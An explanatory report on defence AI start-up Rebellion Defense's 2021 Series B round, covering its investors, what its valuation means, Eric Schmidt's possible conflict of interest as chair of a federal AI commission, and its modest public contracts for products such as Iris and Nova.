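# Rebellion Defense's 2021 Series B: the investors, Eric Schmidt's government role, and what became of the company

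## The company and its September 2021 funding round

Rebellion Defense is an American company that makes artificial intelligence software for the armed forces and security agencies of the United States, Britain and their allies. Three former government technologists founded it in Washington in 2019. In September 2021 it raised about $150 million from venture capital firms at a valuation of $1.15 billion, which made it a unicorn, a private start-up worth $1 billion or more. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, sat on its board and had invested through his venture firm while chairing a federal commission on AI. The company later cut staff and changed chief executives, which is partly why people still argue about the deal.

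The founders knew each other from government work. Chris Lynch, a serial entrepreneur from Seattle, joined the Pentagon in 2015 to set up the Defense Digital Service, a small unit that brought in software engineers from private companies for short tours. He ran it until April 2019. Nextgov's *Defense Tech Startup Led by Former Government Leaders Reaches $1 Billion Valuation*, an interview with Lynch from the month of the deal, gives the fullest account of the founders' earlier posts. Nicole Camarillo had been chief strategist at US Army Cyber Command, and Oliver Lewis had been deputy director of the Government Digital Service, the British civil service's software team. According to Built In's *Rebellion Defense*, a profile on a recruitment site, the three founded the company in July 2019.

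Those careers were a large part of the founders' pitch to investors. The journalist Jonathan Guyer, who investigated the company for *The American Prospect* in early 2021, reported that Camarillo still worked for the Pentagon when the three began calling investors, and that they advertised "her present leadership role in U.S. Army Cyber Command" in their pitch deck. They also promised a "substantial head start" over other start-ups because of their recent knowledge of the Pentagon and Congress. A venture capitalist who would not give his name told Guyer that the pitch was weak because it offered only contacts and know-how, with no new product. This is one anonymous opinion, and investors often back a very young company on its founders alone, but it fairly describes what the company had in 2019.

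By September 2021, Rebellion had about 160 staff and offices in Washington, Seattle and London. Lynch wanted to hire a couple of hundred more people, mostly software engineers. He told Nextgov that the company worked in three areas: giving commanders a full picture of the battlefield, carrying out missions autonomously, and readiness against cyberattack. He would not discuss customers.

### Who put up the money

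Rebellion's first outside money came in 2019. Lynch named the venture firms Venrock and Innovation Endeavors as co-leads in *Pentagon’s Former Top Hacker Wants His Startup to Inject Some Silicon Valley*, Defense One's interview with all three founders that year. A lead investor normally negotiates the terms that the others accept. Guyer put the amount raised in 2019 at $63 million, $13 million more than the founders had first hoped for.

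At least three firms besides Schmidt's Innovation Endeavors contributed to the $63 million, though some accounts credit all of it to Schmidt, the best-known person behind the round. Neither Defense One nor Guyer reported how much of the total was his. Plexal's *Inside the rise of Rebellion Defence, the British-American defence and security unicorn*, an interview with Lewis, dates the company's $11.3 million in seed funding to January 2019. The month looks wrong, since Lynch was still at the Pentagon and the company was founded half a year later.

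The 2021 deal was a Series B, a start-up's second main round of venture capital after its seed money. The news site Axios broke the story. Shield Capital, another venture firm, reposted the Axios headline as *Rebellion Defense raises $150 million at $1 billion valuation* (2021), dated 15 September. The list of investors comes from FedScoop's *Rebellion Defense military tech startup valued at $1B*. The table below combines that list with earlier backers reported by Defense One, Guyer and Built In.

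| Firm | What it is | 2019 money | Series B | Its person on the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight Partners | Venture capital and private equity firm, specialising in fast-growing software companies | – | Co-led | Nick Sinai (joined with the deal) |
| Venrock | Venture firm that the Rockefeller family created | Co-led | Co-led | Nick Beim |
| Innovation Endeavors | Schmidt's venture firm | Co-led | Joined | Eric Schmidt |
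| Lupa Systems | James Murdoch's investment firm | Joined | Joined | James Murdoch |
| Declaration Partners | Investment firm with backing from the family office of David Rubenstein, co-founder of the private equity group Carlyle | – | Joined | – |
| Founders Fund | Venture firm that Peter Thiel co-founded | Joined | – | – |
| Kleiner Perkins | Long-established Silicon Valley venture firm | A backer, round unclear | – | Ted Schlein |

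A dash means only that these reports do not mention the firm in that round, or a director from the firm. Insight and Venrock led the Series B, which is often mistaken for Schmidt's deal. His firm co-led the 2019 round and took part in 2021 without leading. Of the two Series B leads, only Venrock had invested from the start.

The board seats are slightly less certain than the investors. FedScoop confirmed in September 2021 that Schmidt and Murdoch were already directors and that Sinai was joining them. Guyer had named Schlein as a director earlier that year. An undated biography from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, lists Beim as a director, and Built In also lists him as Venrock's representative at the company.

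Sinai was the new director, and his speciality, selling to government, suited Rebellion, whose founders already knew the Pentagon well. He had been deputy chief technology officer of the United States under President Obama and went from the White House to Insight in 2014. According to Insight Partners' biography of him, *Nick Sinai*, he helps the companies the firm invests in to enter the public sector and grow there. He also runs its Government Advisory Board and has sat on the boards of other companies in the same market, including HawkEye 360 and LeoLabs.

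### What the $1.15 billion measures

Trading sets a public company's share price throughout the day, but a private start-up gets a price only when it sells shares, typically every year or two, to a handful of investors who negotiate with it directly. They agree on a pre-money valuation, which is what the company is worth before the new cash arrives. Dividing that by the number of existing shares, including options set aside for staff, gives the price per share that the investors pay for newly created shares. The post-money valuation is that price multiplied by the new total number of shares, which equals the pre-money valuation plus the cash invested.

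Press reports of Rebellion's round gave two numbers, $1 billion in the Axios headline and $1.15 billion in Nextgov. They fit together if the first is pre-money and the second post-money:

- $1,000 million + $150 million = $1,150 million
- $150 million ÷ $1,150 million ≈ 13%

The new shares therefore came to about 13% of the company ($150 million out of $1.15 billion). If $1 billion was the post-money valuation, as Plexal took it to be, the new investors received 15%. The true percentage is probably slightly higher in either case, because Nextgov and FedScoop both put the sum at "more than" $150 million.

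Investors therefore paid only about $150 million. The other $1 billion of the valuation comes from applying the price of the new shares to all the existing ones, which is accurate only if the existing shares are worth as much. In venture deals they usually aren't, because new investors receive preferred shares, which carry contractual rights that the founders' and employees' common shares lack, and often better rights than earlier investors got.

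*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) examines the payments company Square, which also raised $150 million, in October 2014. Investors paid $15.46 a share, and multiplying that price by all 388 million shares and options gave a post-money valuation of $6 billion, which the financial press reported as the company's worth. But the new investors were promised, ahead of every other shareholder, at least $15.46 a share if Square was bought or wound up and at least $18.56 a share if it went public. When Square went public a year later at $9 a share, those investors received enough extra shares to give them $18.56 for each share they had bought, while everyone else's shares were worth $9.

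To correct for this, Gornall and Strebulaev treated each class of share as a set of options on the company's eventual value. They took the price the newest investors had paid per share and solved for the total company value at which such a share, with its protections, would be worth that price. For Square, the result was $2.2 billion. They then did the same for 135 American unicorns, taking the terms from the companies' legal filings. In the published version, *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (*Journal of Financial Economics*, 2020), they found that reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value. Sixty-five of the 135 companies fell below $1 billion once the model accounted for the special terms.

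Rebellion was not in that sample, and neither Nextgov nor FedScoop reported what rights its Series B shares carried, so the paper can't be used to calculate the company's fair value. If its $1.15 billion valuation was overstated by 15%, its fair value would be at the $1 billion threshold, and the average overstatement in the study would put it near $780 million.

The difference matters most when a company does badly. Rebellion's investors put in at least $213 million across 2019 and 2021. If their only protection was the right to get their money back before common shareholders received anything, a sale of the company for less than they had invested would leave the founders and staff with nothing for their common shares, regardless of the earlier headline valuation.

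The $1.15 billion valuation was based on a real price, which professional investors agreed to with their own funds at stake. But they were buying protected shares in a company they hoped would become much larger.

### The case for selling only to defence

Lynch argued that Rebellion would become much larger because warfare was changing. He told Nextgov that defence was moving out of an industrial era and into one where "military superiority will be defined by the flawless execution of software and technology". In his view, most of the engineers who could write such software worked for commercial technology companies and few would ever join the army or the civil service, so somebody had to build a company that they would want to work for. Lewis had made the recruiting pitch to Defense One in 2019, saying that a Stanford graduate could optimise food delivery or come to Rebellion and defend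 democracy.

Sinai explained Insight's investment in nearly the same terms. He told FedScoop, "Software excellence will define America's national security leadership," and praised the team's talent and creativity. He did not mention sales or contracts in his statement.

Unlike most start-ups courting the Pentagon, Rebellion refused to have a civilian business on the side. The usual advice was to be "dual-use", with a product that both soldiers and ordinary businesses could buy. Lynch said that he and his co-founders did not understand why anyone expected this. Lewis told Plexal that he would rather fail with the government as his only customer than "become dual use". He argued that companies get distracted chasing commercial clients, and that this had left the defence market badly served. The founders had been less strict in 2019, when Lynch called commercial products "an opportunity at some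 point down the line".

Because Rebellion turned down civilian customers, it planned to rely on venture money where a dual-use company would rely on civilian revenue. As Lynch pointed out to Defense One, a business customer can sign up for commercial software with a credit card and start paying the same day. A company selling to the Pentagon must first work through several separate sets of procurement rules, and Lewis said that Rebellion's sales could take a year and a half to close. The founders therefore wanted what they called patient capital, money from investors willing to wait longer than usual. Rebellion would use that money to fund its own products and choose for itself what to build, and it would aim to go public, or at least grow much bigger, before anyone bought it.

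Investors had historically disliked funding defence companies. Albergotti (2024), in *Defense tech is having its moment in Silicon Valley*, wrote that the tech industry had shunned ties with the military for years. The reasons were practical as well as moral. Schwartz and Hornstein, in *Missile Interceptor Startup Furientis Attracts Blue-Chip Investors*, noted that government contracts bring in uneven revenue and that the institutions that supply venture funds with money have rules against investing in weapons makers. According to Mathews (2025), in *Shield AI took its drones from the 'Batcave' to the battlefield*, the founders of the drone company Shield AI turned down an initial $5 million because the investor wanted them to drop the military and go commercial. Peter Levine, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and a Shield AI director, told Mathews that funding defence-first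 companies had been "really, really uncommon, if non-existent".

Lynch criticized venture firms that professed an interest in national security but stayed out of the field, telling Nextgov, "I think it's chickenshit for the firms that don't." He added that Rebellion had won over firms with dual-use investments but no purely military ones. Another backer, Founders Fund, had already invested in Anduril, a young weapons maker.

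People who knew the Pentagon as well as Lynch did made a respectable case for the other side. Raj Shah, who had run the Defense Department's Silicon Valley outpost before co-founding Shield Capital, told the Pentagon's own start-up network, NSIN (2023), that his firm's thesis was that companies whose products have both commercial and government uses will outperform. An eighteen-month sales cycle is a good argument for that view, because civilian customers can keep a company going through a late government order that would otherwise send it back to its investors.

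Since 2021 the money has come, as Lynch expected. American defence start-ups raised $299 million in 2019 and $2.5 billion in 2024, according to PitchBook data cited by Fortune (2025). Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) put the total for the first five months of 2026 at $14.6 billion, though it may use different definitions. This growth supports Rebellion's own model less than it appears to, because Mathews dated the real change in attitudes to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after the Series B had closed, and the companies that gained most from that change make hardware. Even Shield AI, which regards its autonomy software as its main innovation, got only about 30% of its revenue from that software in the year to March 2025.

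Rebellion Defense, which now calls itself Rebellion Industries, has since given up its defence-only position. Its website advertises radar and software to protect "every critical asset both commercial and military", and its leading example is the data centre.

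## Eric Schmidt as investor and government adviser

When Eric Schmidt first invested in Rebellion, he held two posts advising the US government on military technology. According to *Eric Schmidt’s Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending*, a critical report from the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, he chaired the Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020 and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) from 2018 to 2021. The board was a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, and the NSCAI was a temporary body that Congress set up to recommend policy on AI and defence. Both were advisory and had no contracts to award, but they could influence what the Pentagon spent money on, and Rebellion had chosen to sell only to governments.

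### How the dates overlap

| Date | Schmidt's government work | Rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Becomes chair of the Defense Innovation Board | – |
| 2018 | Becomes chair of NSCAI | – |
| July 2019 | NSCAI delivers its initial report | Founders start the company; Schmidt's venture firm invests |
| 2020 | Leaves the Defense Innovation Board | Wins an Air Force data-network contract (November) |
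| 23 February 2021 | Testifies to the Senate on defence technology | – |
| 1 March 2021 | NSCAI publishes its final report | – |
| 15 September 2021 | Still chair of NSCAI | Axios reports the Series B |
| 1 October 2021 | NSCAI dissolves | – |

Schmidt was still chair of the National Security Commission on AI when news of the round broke, sixteen days before the commission closed. The closing date comes from a September 2021 Executive Gov notice, *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*. Investors usually take weeks or months to negotiate a deal of this size, so he was almost certainly chair throughout the talks.

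The commission had published its main findings by then, but it was still pressing for action on them. In March, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony* that they would spend the commission's remaining time helping Congress and the president act on the report. By September, according to Executive Gov, more than 19 of the commission's recommendations were in the previous year's defence act and Congress was considering others for the next one.

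Schmidt had also become chair before Rebellion existed, so he could not have taken the post to help the company. The timing is still awkward for him, because he chose to invest in a new defence contractor while he was already advising its main customer.

### What the commission wanted the Pentagon to buy

The commission asked for annual spending on military AI research to rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021).

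Schmidt (2021) had asked for the same increase six days before the report came out, in *Emerging Technologies and Defense*, written testimony he gave to the Senate Armed Services Committee in a personal capacity. He also wrote that much of the technology the military needed was already on the commercial market and that the Pentagon should "buy more of it". He complained that the Pentagon had no record of significant spending on digital technology from "non-traditional vendors", meaning companies outside the established defence industry, and that private investors were putting less money into national security AI as a result. Rebellion was a non-traditional vendor, and news of its Series B came less than seven months after the testimony. Schmidt mentioned his work "in the private sector" but named neither Rebellion nor any other investment.

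Other recommendations were close to the three areas in which Lynch said the company worked. The commission wanted the Pentagon to define, by the end of 2021, a common network through which all the services could share data and run AI software, which is close to Rebellion's work on giving commanders a full picture of the battlefield. It wanted AI-enabled defences against cyberattack. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and argued that the military could use well-tested ones lawfully. GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* also lists the commission's proposal for "AI delivery teams" at every combatant command, the headquarters that direct operations in the field. These teams might have bought Rebellion's software or written their own.

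Most of the money the commission requested would have gone outside the Pentagon. Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) sorted the requests by agency and put the total at more than $170 billion over several years. The Pentagon's share came to about $13.7 billion, or 8%. That figure is too low, because the table counts the $8 billion research target once and the commission meant it to be annual. Even so, the largest sums were for civilian research, a new National Technology Foundation and subsidies for chip factories, none of which Rebellion was in a position to win. The commission also wanted a digital academy and a reserve corps to bring technologists into government, which, if anything, would have competed with Rebellion for engineers.

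Federal Budget IQ called the total "aspirational", given the limits on what Congress could spend.

### The critics' case

John Davisson, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit group in Washington, told Guyer in early 2021 that Schmidt had "many, many financial incentives" to make sure that the Pentagon and other agencies adopted AI aggressively. Davisson thought it was strange for someone with so many financial ties to chair the commission. By Guyer's count, Schmidt had invested in more than half a dozen start-ups that sold AI to the government.

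Guyer reported that Rebellion's website had no biography for Schmidt, a company director, only a photograph linked to his profile at the Defense Innovation Board. Guyer also reported that Schmidt dropped by the office to chat, and that the founders had pitched the company to investors as "an unconstrained 'Project Maven'". Maven was the Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that first used AI to analyse drone video. Some Google engineers had resigned in protest over Google's work on it.

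Schmidt acknowledged his dual role at the commission's first public event, in November 2019. Sitting beside a Google executive and the general who had run Maven, he joked that he was probably the only person in the world who could say "I work with and for both of them." He then asked each to explain how Maven had gone better than the press had reported. Guyer thought this was marketing for Google at a government event. Guyer also reported Schmidt's statement that he had played no part in winning Google the Maven work.

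Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised the matter with Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin on 13 December 2022, relying largely on investigations by CNBC and the technology site Protocol. Warren (2022) said Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest" because the commission's recommendations could send money to companies in which he and his partners had invested more than $2 billion. She was also concerned that the Pentagon might not have enforced its own rules for advisers.

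She named Rebellion once, as one of several defence contractors that Innovation Endeavors had backed. Quoting Protocol, she wrote that the Air Force had selected Rebellion to receive up to $950 million, which is a ceiling, not a sum the company was paid. She did not allege that Schmidt had influenced the award.

Part of Warren's evidence does not fit Rebellion well. To show what Schmidt stood to gain, she cited the commission's call to double federal AI research to $32 billion a year. Schmidt and colleagues had specified that this figure was for non-defence research. That money might have helped other companies in his portfolio, but Rebellion had far more to gain from the $8 billion military target, which Warren left out. Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO’s Conflicts of Interest* (2022), the accompanying press release, also dated the commission's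 final report to "late 2021", around or after the funding round, although the report came out six months before the round.

Warren put ten questions to Austin and asked for answers by 17 January 2023. They included whether the Pentagon had excused Schmidt from any ethics rule, whether it had asked any member of either body to sell investments or stay out of meetings, and whether it had known which present or future contractors Innovation Endeavors had invested in. No reply appears to be public. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) included the letter in a July 2023 list of her past work on Pentagon ethics but mentioned no answer.

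### The case for Schmidt

Schmidt declined, through spokespeople, to talk to Guyer. Guyer quoted a defence from Robert Work, the commission's vice chair and a former deputy defence secretary, who said that the members together watched for conflicts of interest at their meetings and kept the conversation away from "improper discussions of particular commercial interests".

Congress and the executive branch had also chosen people from industry on purpose. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, they nominated all 15 commissioners, who were technologists, business executives, academics and national security professionals, and who agreed on the report by consensus. In *Playing Both Sides*, an article for EPIC, Winters (2022) objected that the members included executives of Google, Oracle and Amazon, which all regularly compete for defence contracts. Congress would have found this hard to avoid entirely.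 Many of the people who understood commercial AI in 2018 worked for companies that sold it or owned shares in them, and a commission without them would have known less about its subject. But the consensus is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because several of the commissioners had their own reasons to want more government spending on AI.

Schmidt's earlier record helps him more, because he gave much the same advice before he had a stake in Rebellion as he did afterwards. Jack Shanahan, the general who ran Maven, told Guyer that Schmidt was already telling the Pentagon under President Obama that AI would change everything it did. In April 2018, a year before Lynch left the Defense Digital Service, Schmidt told Congress that the unit should grow to hundreds of people. He was not disinterested then either, since he led and held shares in Google's parent company for part of that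 earlier period.

Rebellion was also a small part of Schmidt's wealth. The size of his stake is not public, and accounts differ on whether he invested only through Innovation Endeavors or also individually, as Tech Transparency Project reported. If he controlled a fifth of the company, his stake would have been worth about $230 million at the Series B price, a little over 1% of the $19 billion fortune that the group attributed to him. He seems unlikely to have shaped a national strategy around that. His AI investments as a whole are a more plausible motive, and Davisson was talking about those.

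### What the ethics rules required

As commission chair, Schmidt was a special government employee, a part-time or temporary federal adviser subject to only some of the ethics rules for full-time officials. Tech Transparency Project noted in a separate investigation that these rules barred him from using public office for private gain.

The most serious conflict-of-interest rule is a criminal law. As Warren summarised it for Austin, an adviser may not participate "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" that affects his own financial interests. The law treats a company's interests as an adviser's own if he is one of its directors, so Schmidt's board seat would have counted even if he had owned no shares. The penalties include up to five years in prison or, in 2022, a civil fine of up to $110,107 for each infraction. The Pentagon also requires its advisers to sign a statement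 disqualifying themselves from particular matters that could affect anything on their financial disclosure.

Whether he could have broken this law depends mostly on what a "particular matter" is. Federal ethics regulations limit the term to decisions focused on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them, which excludes broad policy affecting a large and varied group. Picking Rebellion for a contract would certainly be a particular matter. Telling Congress that the Pentagon should spend $8 billion a year on AI research probably wouldn't be, since the money would be spread over universities, laboratories and many companies. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about advice to buy more from start-ups that sell AI to the military.

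So Schmidt could have had an obvious financial interest in the commission's advice without breaking any law by giving it. Davisson and Warren have a good case that this was a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, but neither identified a particular matter concerning Rebellion in which he took part. Warren's proposed remedy included a new law that would hold special government employees to the same ethics laws as other federal employees.

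Schmidt, like all the commissioners, filed a financial disclosure. Guyer found that it ran to 38 pages, while most of the others were between 7 and 11. The length reflects how much he owned and is not evidence about his conduct. Winters wrote that the government withheld the whole document from the public under the Freedom of Information Act.

Confidential filing is reasonable if ethics officials compare each form with the adviser's agenda and tell him when to recuse himself. But outsiders have to trust that the officials did so, and the commission had made that difficult. In its final report, the commission presented transparency as one of its two guiding principles and counted five public meetings and more than 2,500 released pages. According to Winters, however, it had at first refused to follow the open-government laws, and opened its meetings and records only after EPIC sued and won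 a court order.

Secrecy was less of an issue with Rebellion than with Schmidt's other holdings, because the company advertised that he sat on its board. Warren cited a contrasting example, his investment in Beacon, a freight-software company. Schmidt had disclosed it to the government, but nobody publicly connected it with his advisory work until 2022. The missing facts about Rebellion are how much of it he owned and what, if anything, officials told him to do about his stake.

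Schmidt publicly disclosed his tie to Rebellion on a much simpler form in May 2023, when he testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He appeared as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group he funds as a private successor to the commission. House rules require outside witnesses to declare whether they are directors, officers or advisers of any organisation with an interest in the subject, and the House publishes the answers within about a day of the hearing. Schmidt's *Witness Disclosure Requirement* lists four companies, including Rebellion Defense. It doesn't give the size of his stake, and he didn't have to list Rebellion's federal contracts because the question on contracts covered only himself and the group he represented. The public got no such statement from him for his three years as chair of the commission.

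Whether Schmidt ever recused himself from a discussion because of his investments is unknown. Work described members monitoring one another, which is not the same as recusal. If the commission kept to general policy, there may have been nothing specific for Schmidt to recuse himself from. He could hardly have recused himself from AI as a whole and remained chair of a commission on AI. The practical alternatives were to sell his stakes or to get a formal waiver, which the law allows for advisory committee members when the government's need for their expertise outweighs the conflict. Warren's questions about waivers and sales were therefore good ones, and the lack of a public answer matters.

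### Whether his advice helped Rebellion

Rebellion won its place on the Air Force contract in November 2020, so the commission's final report, published the following March, came too late to help it win. The contract is the obvious place to look for a benefit because it concerned a shared data network, which the commission also recommended. In a note to his February testimony, Schmidt himself described the proposed network as "well-aligned" with work the Pentagon was already doing.

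This does not rule out earlier influence. The commission had issued interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and Schmidt also served on the Defense Innovation Board for part of that time. Still, Guyer, Winters and Warren produced no document or witness connecting him with the Air Force's choice or any other award to the company.

Little of the money that the commission requested had arrived by the time of the Series B. Warren's example of Congress responding to the report was $75 million in the Senate's version of a defence bill, and the Senate committee's report on that bill dates from July 2022, ten months after the round. Investors in 2021 may well have expected military AI budgets to grow, but they could have got that idea from the general alarm in Washington about China as well as from the commission.

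Schmidt may have gained more from what he learned as an adviser than from anything he recommended. He visited some 100 military installations in that role, Guyer reported, and Warren cited a ProPublica investigation which found that board members could talk to anyone at the Pentagon about all but the most secret programmes. An investor with that access would have an unusually good idea of what the military lacked and might pay for. It would be very difficult to prove that such knowledge led to a specific investment, and this kind of advantage is also hard to police with rules about particular matters.

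### The company's other government ties

Rebellion had many connections in Washington besides Schmidt. In November 2020 President-elect Joe Biden's transition team included two Rebellion employees, as many as Amazon had and one more than Google. Guyer identified them as Victor Garcia, an engineer who helped to coordinate the transition at the Defense Department, and David Holmes, an engineering manager who worked on the Education Department and the Social Security Administration. No one listed on the team came from a major defence contractor.

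Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, told Guyer it was "sure odd" for a year-old start-up to have two people there. Glueck was not a neutral observer, since Oracle competes for government business and had an executive on Schmidt's commission, but his surprise was reasonable. Only Garcia's role raises a real question, because the Defense Department was Rebellion's most important customer, while Holmes worked on agencies that had little to do with the company's business.

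In January 2021 the Biden team also made David Recordon director of technology in the White House's administrative office. Recordon had run information technology in the Obama White House and had advised Rebellion when it started.

Ash Carter, who also advised the company, had created Schmidt's position on the Defense Innovation Board while defence secretary. Rebellion's executives included Bob Daigle, who had directed the Pentagon's cost-assessment office until 2019, and Tony Ierardi, a retired lieutenant general who had done similar work for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In London, the company hired a former chief of staff of the Ministry of Defence.

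Rebellion also paid for policy research. In 2020 it funded a task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The task force urged intelligence agencies to use more machine learning. Its co-chair, Avril Haines, became Biden's director of national intelligence. Biden chose Kathleen Hicks, whom the project listed as a senior adviser, as deputy defence secretary. The think tank said it stood behind the independence of its scholars. Guyer wrote that Rebellion won government awards partly because of this kind of sponsorship, but he did not identify an award that resulted from it.

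Guyer saw Schmidt "on all sides of all transactions", but he gave no evidence that Schmidt arranged any of these appointments. The founders' careers explain most of them at least as well as Schmidt's influence would. Lynch had joined the government through the US Digital Service, an Obama initiative, and hired from the circle of technologists that an incoming Democratic administration would naturally call on.

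## Whether the contracts supported the valuation

Rebellion had turned away civilian customers, so only government contracts could justify its $1.15 billion valuation. The contracts journalists had found by the end of 2022 were worth a few million dollars, very little for a company valued that highly. But journalists could see only part of Rebellion's sales, and its investors were paying for possible future sales.

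### Iris, Nova and Project Maven

Rebellion's first product, Iris, is for people who have more sensor data than they can monitor. A warship's sensors pick up very small objects, most of them harmless, and the crew must decide which ones need attention. Iris runs on top of the ship's existing systems, tracks each object, predicts what it will do next and helps the crew assign weapons to targets.

Ben FitzGerald, who became Rebellion's chief executive in late 2023, said in Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025) that a crew should keep an eye on anything that identifies itself as an airliner but is smaller and much slower than a passenger jet. He said a human should also look at a ship that identifies itself as an oil tanker but is moving faster than any tanker ever has. Brent Sadler, a naval specialist at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank,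 told Defense One that such software could pick out the few suspicious boats in a fleet of 200. He said the task becomes more urgent in wartime, because the navy must predict where a target is heading and be sure it has the right one.

Nova, Rebellion Defense's cybersecurity product, tests computer networks by automatically and continuously imitating an attacker. Organisations have traditionally hired people to run such tests for a week or two at a time, but new weaknesses can appear after they leave. In April 2023, the company announced that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, had placed a follow-on order for Nova.

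The founders' model for the company was Project Maven. The Pentagon wanted software that could label and sort thousands of hours of drone video, and in late 2017 it hired Google through another contractor. When Google's employees found out, thousands protested because the company had kept the work secret and because they thought combining AI with surveillance set a dangerous precedent. Google did not renew the contract. Lynch thought Google should have stood by the military's mission despite the criticism, according to Vox's *Inside the chaos at Washington’s most connected military tech startup* (2022), Guyer's second investigation of Rebellion. Rebellion would hire people who wanted to do military work, so it would be less likely to face a revolt.

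### The contracts known by the end of 2022

Guyer's article for Vox is the most detailed public account of what the Pentagon bought from Rebellion. It gives amounts for four pieces of work.

| Work | Amount | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Maven subcontract to analyse captured enemy material (early 2021) | $700,000 | Rebellion stopped work, according to two former employees |
| Maven-related work to colourise satellite images | $650,000 | Still under way in December 2022 |
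| Similar image work for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | $600,000 | The Pentagon ended it after the experiment failed, according to a former senior official; Rebellion disputes this |
| Share of a Special Operations Command award to modernise surveillance systems | $633,600 | Not reported |

Together they come to about $2.6 million.

The Maven subcontract mattered most to the company. Rebellion's task was to turn captured material, including data from enemy fighters' phones, into something military users could act on. The company was so keen that it pledged to spend five or six times what it would earn, or roughly $3.5 million to $4.2 million on a $700,000 job. This may have been reasonable, since start-ups often lose money on their first important customer in the hope that others will follow, and Rebellion had enough venture money to cover the loss. But former employees told Vox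 that the development team was frustrated with the terms and with how much data it could use, and the company gave up. Rebellion said that it did not comment on specific contracts.

The two image contracts had the simpler purpose of adding colour to satellite pictures so that AI could label them more easily. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which paid for one of them, was then the Pentagon's main office for spreading AI through the armed forces. The claim that its experiment failed comes from a single unnamed official who knew the contract. Rebellion disputed the official's account but did not give its own.

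Rebellion was one of many contractors on the Special Operations Command award, and others worked on internet surveillance and phone tracking. Jack Poulson of Tech Inquiry, a watchdog group that studies military contracts, told Vox that Rebellion was "far from the most interesting player" on the award.

Vox reported no order to Rebellion under the Air Force data-network contract, which had a $950 million ceiling. Its account also does not indicate that any agency obligated, or legally committed, any of that money.

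The company also sold licences for Nova to the Air Force, Special Operations Command and the Naval Postgraduate School. Vox did not report the prices.

### The sceptics' case

Vox put Rebellion's public US military contracts for 2022 at about $5.5 million. Dividing the valuation by that figure gives a rough idea of how far the price had run ahead of sales:

- $1,150 million ÷ $5.5 million ≈ 209

Contracting specialists told Vox that a company would eventually need about $100 million of government work to be worth $1.15 billion. Its valuation would then be 11.5 times the value of that work, a ratio that investors in 2021 would not have found unusual for a fast-growing software company. Rebellion's public contracts would have had to grow about eighteenfold to reach $100 million.

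Two other firms had sold more. Two Six Technologies, a software company, had about $105 million in obligations for the year, and BigBear, an AI company, had roughly $16 million, only about three times Rebellion's total. BigBear is the more useful comparison because it had raised a similar amount to Rebellion. Vox did not report either firm's valuation, so the figures show that Rebellion sold less, but they don't show that it was more overpriced.

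In its own 2023 investigation, Forbes counted $7.2 million in publicly listed contracts, but two summaries of the article disagree on the period. According to *Military AI Startup Rebellion Defense*, the total covers both 2022 and 2023. If so, and if Forbes counted as Vox did, the 2023 contracts came to only about $1.7 million. Best of AI's *How Rebellion Defense, the $1 billion military AI startup* attributes the whole sum to 2023, which would mean growth of about 31% on the year before. Even on this more favorable reading, the valuation was 160 times the public contracts, and at 31% a year Rebellion would have needed nearly ten more years to reach $100 million.

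Best of AI adds that many of the company's agreements with government agencies were free trials that the agencies let lapse, and that Nova never found many users. The lapsed trials are more damaging than the low totals, which might only mean that the Pentagon was slow to pay. Free trials are a normal way to sell software, but an agency that lets one lapse has decided that the product isn't good enough, or at least that it isn't worth the trouble of buying.

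Some former staff doubted that Rebellion was selling AI. One engineer told Vox, "They don't really have any AI products." Another said that the company used AI but that none of it was valuable. According to Vox, many of the products depended on ordinary data processing, but Rebellion called its technology "proven".

FitzGerald's later account of Iris gives the engineer some support. He wanted it to flag any ship travelling at 95% or more of its top speed, which requires only a simple rule and a list of top speeds. Predicting where a ship will go next is a better use for machine learning. But a navy has no reason to care which method the software uses if it draws a sailor's attention to the right ship, so this complaint counts more against the marketing than the product. It could still matter to the valuation, because investors were paying for an AI company and a competitor can easily copy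 simple rules.

Joseph Malchow, founding partner of the investment firm Hanover, told Vox that "Made for Pentagon" companies "don't work, never were going to work". Lynch and Lewis had heard this argument many times and built the company on the opposite view. The low contract totals fit Malchow's view, but one struggling company can't settle whether he is right, particularly when former employees blamed bad management for its undeveloped products.

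Critics also point to Rebellion's lobbying. Forbes reported that the company spent $430,000 lobbying the federal government on AI, and *Military AI Startup Rebellion Defense* dates this spending to 2022 and 2023. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Rebellion Defense, Inc* lists four lobbyists, two of whom had worked for the congressional committees that write spending bills. If Forbes's figures for lobbying and contracts cover the same two years, Rebellion spent about six cents on lobbying for every dollar of public contracts. That ratio looks high only because the contracts were small, and the lobbying came to about 0.2% of the $213 million the company had raised. A firm whose only customers are governments also has a reason to talk to the people who set their budgets.

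### What the public totals leave out

Public contract totals undercount the government work of a company like Rebellion because they exclude classified contracts and often miss subcontracts. The government pays the main contractor, which then pays the subcontractors. Guyer, for example, learned of the Special Operations Command work from a previously unpublished contract.

Vox's total also covered only the American military. A strict military count would exclude foreign sales and the National Nuclear Security Administration's money for Nova, since that agency belongs to the Department of Energy. Rebellion Defense announced a follow-on contract with Britain's Ministry of Defence in March 2023 for Iris Extract, a version of the software for analysing difficult datasets. The company closed its British operations later that year.

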